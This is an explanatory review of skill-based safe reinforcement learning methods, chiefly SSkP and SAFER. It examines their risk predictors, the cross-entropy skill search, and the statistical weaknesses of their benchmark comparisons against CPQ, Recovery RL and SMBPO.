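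They tested SAFER on grasping tasks modelled on the board game Operation. A robot arm must lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. On six test tasks, the agent trained for 50,000 steps with a reward for success but no cost signal. SAFER succeeded in 21% to 89% of attempts, depending on the task, and no baseline exceeded 34% on any task.

The violation counts support the argument about safe data on some tasks. On the first task, SAFER had 610 violations, plain SAC had 2,045, and PARROT, an earlier method that learns only from good examples, had 6,332. PARROT also had more violations than SAC on two other tasks, but fewer on the remaining three. SAFER and PARROT had similar counts on two tasks, given the variation between runs. The comparison included no baselines that learn from a cost signal, so it can't be used to judge CPQ or Recovery RL.

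### How Safe Skill Planning estimates risk

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, combined SPiRL's skill model with a risk predictor. Zhang and Guo (2026) published a revised version under the same title in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. Each skill lasts 10 steps and is represented by a vector of 10 numbers. The predictor $P(s,z)$ estimates the probability that skill $z$, started in state $s$, will lead to a violation.

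Training needs examples of unsafe and safe decisions. SSkP labels a decision as unsafe if a violation followed within 10 steps. It leaves all other decisions unlabeled rather than calling them safe, because a robot may already be losing its balance without falling within that time. This is called positive-unlabeled learning, where "positive" means known to be unsafe.

Let $L_1$ be the average of $-\log P$ over a set of examples, which is low when the predictor calls them unsafe, and $L_0$ the average of $-\log(1-P)$, which is low when it calls them safe. If a share $\omega$ of all decisions is unsafe, SSkP minimizes

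$$\omega\,L_1(\text{unsafe})+\max\big(0,\;L_0(\text{unlabeled})-\omega\,L_0(\text{unsafe})\big).$$

The subtraction removes the estimated contribution of unsafe decisions hidden in the unlabeled data. For example, let $\omega=0.2$, and suppose the predictor gives unsafe decisions a risk of 0.8 and safe ones a risk of 0.1. The unlabeled loss is

$$0.2\times1.609+0.8\times0.105=0.406.$$

Subtracting $0.2\times1.609=0.322$ leaves 0.084, the contribution of the safe decisions alone. This works if the hidden unsafe decisions resemble the known ones. In SSkP they may not, since the known ones come from the last 10 steps before a violation and the hidden ones often come from earlier.

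The way SSkP pairs states with skills is a larger problem. For each recorded state, it draws a skill from the skill prior instead of encoding the actions that followed. Suppose a recorded robot lunges forward and falls. SSkP may pair the state before the lunge with a skill for a careful step and label the pair as unsafe. The label depends on what the robot did, but the drawn skill depends only on the state, so the demonstrations can teach the predictor which states are dangerous but not which skill is safer in a given state.

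Online training can supply that information because SSkP stores the skill the agent executed. But SSkP also adds a pair for each intermediate state, again with a skill drawn from the prior. When a skill runs for all 10 steps, only one of the 10 new pairs contains the executed skill.

### Choosing among 512 skills

Before each decision, SSkP searches for a low-risk skill:

1. It starts from the normal distribution over skills that the policy proposes.
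2. It samples 512 skills and predicts the risk of each.
3. It keeps the 64 with the lowest risk and fits a new normal distribution to them.
4. It repeats the sampling and selection until it has done six rounds, then draws the skill to execute from the final distribution.

This is the cross-entropy method, a general search procedure that needs only the predicted risks and no gradients. Reward affects the search only through the policy's initial proposal.

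The search can move far from that proposal. If predicted risk falls steadily along one direction of the skill space, keeping the safest eighth of the skills moves the average by about 1.65 standard deviations of the policy's original distribution in the first round. Each round also reduces the spread to 43% of its previous value. After six rounds, the average has moved by about 2.9 of the original standard deviations, and the policy would choose a skill that far out only about 0.2% of the time. The spread is then below 1% of its original value, so the skills the agent tries barely vary in that direction.

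Recovery RL hands control to a recovery policy only when estimated risk exceeds a threshold, whereas SSkP searches for a lower-risk skill before every decision. Even if every skill has a predicted risk between 0.001 and 0.002, the search moves towards 0.001, regardless of the effect on reward. The preprint's pseudocode starts this search from the skill prior, although the text describes starting from the policy. Starting from the prior would leave the trained policy with no influence on which skill the agent executes. The journal version corrects the pseudocode.

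SSkP trains its policy with SPiRL's variant of SAC and updates the risk predictor after each episode.

### The comparison with CPQ, Recovery RL and SMBPO

The experiment used the four simulated robots from SMBPO's own tests (Ant, Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid), where any violation ends the episode. Every method trained online for one million steps. The preprint reports three runs per method, and the journal version reports five.

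The main plots show average episode reward against the cumulative number of violations. CPQ started with a higher reward than the others, accumulated the fewest violations and ended with a very low reward. Its curve is short because it had few violations, although it trained for the same million steps as the others. SSkP reached a higher reward than Recovery RL on all four robots and than SMBPO on all except Ant. Zhang and Guo write that on Ant SMBPO failed to learn a good policy, much like CPQ.

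They also score each run by dividing reward per step by total violations, so higher scores are better. The table shows these scores multiplied by 1,000, with the standard deviations from the journal version.

| Robot | CPQ | SMBPO | Recovery RL | SSkP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11.80 ± 2.17 | 28.68 ± 16.74 | 13.12 ± 13.20 | 23.54 ± 15.96 |
| Cheetah | 92.25 ± 44.68 | 147.00 ± 37.63 | 146.30 ± 21.98 | 173.72 ± 28.66 |
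| Hopper | 6.21 ± 0.71 | 5.74 ± 1.15 | 7.10 ± 1.91 | 8.86 ± 1.93 |
| Humanoid | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.72 ± 0.34 |

### A ratio that a nearly idle agent can win

Dividing by violations favours agents that do very little. The following numbers are invented.

| Agent | Reward per step | Violations | Ratio × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs well but sometimes falls | 3.00 | 1,500 | 2.0 |
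| Barely moves | 0.05 | 10 | 5.0 |

Over a million steps, the running robot collects 60 times as much reward as the nearly idle one, but the nearly idle one's ratio is two and a half times as high. The ratio is undefined for an agent that never falls. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations has a similar bias.

The problem seems to affect the results. SMBPO has the highest score on Ant, 28.68 against 23.54 for SSkP, although it supposedly failed to learn a good policy there. It must have had few enough violations to make up for its low reward. On Hopper, CPQ scores higher than SMBPO, even though Zhang and Guo describe CPQ as unable to learn.

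The ratio supports the finding that CPQ earned little reward. CPQ had the fewest violations, which should have raised its ratio, but its ratio was still lower than SSkP's on every robot. If we ignore variation between runs, this means CPQ's reward per step was at most 70% of SSkP's on Hopper and roughly half or less on the other robots.

Averaging the ratio over runs makes it even less stable. Suppose three runs each earn 1 per step, with 10, 50 and 50 violations. Their scores are 100, 20 and 20, which average 47, and the first run contributes 71% of the total score. If each run had 37 violations, the total number of violations would be nearly the same, but the average score would be 27.

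### Too few runs to rank the methods

The standard deviations are large compared with the gaps between methods. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. The next table compares SSkP with the best other method on each robot, assuming the stated count of five runs is correct.

| Robot | Best other method | SSkP's lead | Standard error of the lead |
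|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | SMBPO | −5.14 | 10.3 |
| Cheetah | SMBPO | 26.72 | 21.2 |
| Hopper | Recovery RL | 1.76 | 1.2 |
| Humanoid | Recovery RL | 0.01 | 0.19 |

With five runs per method, a lead must be at least 2.3 standard errors to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these leads comes close. If the true differences were as large as the measured ones, an experiment would need about 160 runs per method on Ant and about 25 on Cheetah to have an 80% chance of detecting them.

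SSkP's lead over CPQ is clearer, at 3.4 standard errors on Cheetah and 2.9 on Hopper, both significant with five runs. Its leads on Ant and Humanoid are not significant, and none of the four leads would be significant with three runs.

The number of runs is uncertain. One version reports three runs and the other five, yet all 16 averages are identical to two decimal places. Two more runs would almost certainly have changed some of the averages, so one of the reported counts is probably wrong.

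### What could have held CPQ back

Zhang and Guo attribute CPQ's failure to pretraining its policy on the demonstrations, and write that SSkP and Recovery RL avoid this. The distinction is not entirely clear, because SSkP learns its decoder and skill prior from the same demonstrations and penalizes its policy for departing from that prior, and Recovery RL pretrains a recovery policy.

The experiment doesn't test their explanation, which would require running CPQ without pretraining. The ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, all concern SSkP. One version samples 512 skills once and takes the least risky, and another has no risk predictor. Both did worse than the full method on Ant and Hopper, and the version without a predictor did worst. Learned skills alone therefore don't account for SSkP's results. But no ablation plans over single actions, so it remains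 unclear whether the skills helped.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, provide better evidence about pretraining. They pretrained a policy and critics with CPQ, then continued training online with SAC-Lagrangian. On BallCircle, with a cost limit of 20, the pretrained agent's cost stayed far below the limit and its reward remained low. The pretrained agent did worse than one that started from random networks.

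They attribute the stall to the critics. Most recorded steps have no cost, so the pretrained cost critic gives familiar actions very low estimates, while CPQ has deliberately raised the estimates for unfamiliar actions. The policy therefore stays close to the recorded behaviour, even where new actions would earn more reward within the cost limit. The multiplier adds to the problem because offline training provides no starting value that suits the pretrained policy.

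Their method, Marvel, keeps the pretrained policy but refits both critics to the recorded data, without CPQ's penalty on unfamiliar actions, before online training. It then uses an adaptive PID controller to adjust the multiplier. On BallCircle, Marvel quickly found a policy with much higher reward within the limit, so a pretrained policy is not necessarily a handicap. However, the agents in these tests continued training with SAC-Lagrangian, while Zhang and Guo continued with CPQ itself.

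CPQ's objective may have made the problem worse. If its check for unfamiliar actions stayed active online and still relied on an autoencoder trained only on demonstrations, the check would keep treating new actions as unfamiliar however often the agent tried them safely. Zhang and Guo say they continued training CPQ online, but not whether they changed this check.

They also don't report CPQ's cost limit or how they tuned the algorithm. The limit matters in these tasks because if a violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the true $Q_c$ can never exceed 1. The lowest limit that Liu and colleagues use in the benchmark behind this CPQ code is 10. At that limit, every action would pass the test unless CPQ had artificially raised its cost estimate, so the limit would do nothing to prevent falls and CPQ would mainly avoid unfamiliar actions. With a limit of zero, even a tiny positive estimate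 would remove an action's future reward, and CPQ could stop learning.

The rewards may also have been unsuitable for CPQ, because negative rewards can make it favour unsafe actions. Thomas and colleagues subtract a small penalty for large actions from the reward for moving forwards, so a robot that moves its legs without advancing can receive a negative reward.

### Demonstrations from one of the rivals

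According to the journal version's supplement, Zhang and Guo collected the demonstrations by recording 100,000 transitions from an SMBPO agent that had trained for 10 million steps. The methods used this data differently.

| Method | Received demonstrations | What it learned from them |
|---|---|---|
| SSkP | Yes | Skills, skill prior and risk predictor |
| Recovery RL | Yes | Safety critic and recovery policy |
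| CPQ | Yes | Policy and critics |
| SMBPO | No | Nothing; it starts with data from a random policy |

The demonstrator had 10 times as much online training as any method in the comparison, and the violation counts exclude its falls. SMBPO had to learn from scratch in one million steps, although the designer tells it which states are unsafe. SSkP's lead over SMBPO therefore reflects the trained agent's data as well as the method.

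The data suited some methods better than others. Recovery RL was built to learn from many examples of failure, but Zhang and Guo note that demonstrations from a trained safe agent contain very few violations. CPQ was designed for mixtures of safe and unsafe behaviour, and its original experiment had 2 million samples per robot, 20 times as many as in this comparison. SSkP was designed for demonstrations with few known violations.

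SSkP also depends heavily on how much of this data it receives, as a test in the journal version shows.

| Share of the demonstrations | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.54 | 8.86 |
| 50% | 19.30 | 7.96 |
| 20% | 15.09 | 6.17 |
| 10% | 10.06 | 4.94 |

SSkP still scores higher than every other method on Hopper with half the data, but with a tenth of it, or 10,000 transitions, it scores lower than all three baselines on both robots. Recovery RL and CPQ kept the full dataset in that comparison, but SMBPO had no demonstrations.

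The predicted risks are weaker evidence for the method than the actual violations in the ablations. Zhang and Guo show that predicted risk falls over the six rounds of the search, and within four on Ant and Cheetah. But a search that repeatedly keeps the lowest predictions should lower predicted risk whether or not the predictions are accurate.

### Replications and later work

As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of the SSkP experiment and no public code for it. The 2026 paper adds standard deviations, the test with less data and more detail about training, but it repeats the comparison with the same baselines. It doesn't test SSkP on Safety Gym or DSRL, where published CPQ scores could be used to check the CPQ implementation.

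Other work on skills has mostly aimed at faster learning. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024), also by Zhang and Guo, learns skills from a mix of expert and cheaper demonstrations. It also describes SkiMo, which predicts the state a whole skill will lead to and plans with those predictions. A safe version of SkiMo could check where a skill is likely to end as well as its predicted risk, and comparing it with SSkP would show whether the extra information prevents falls.
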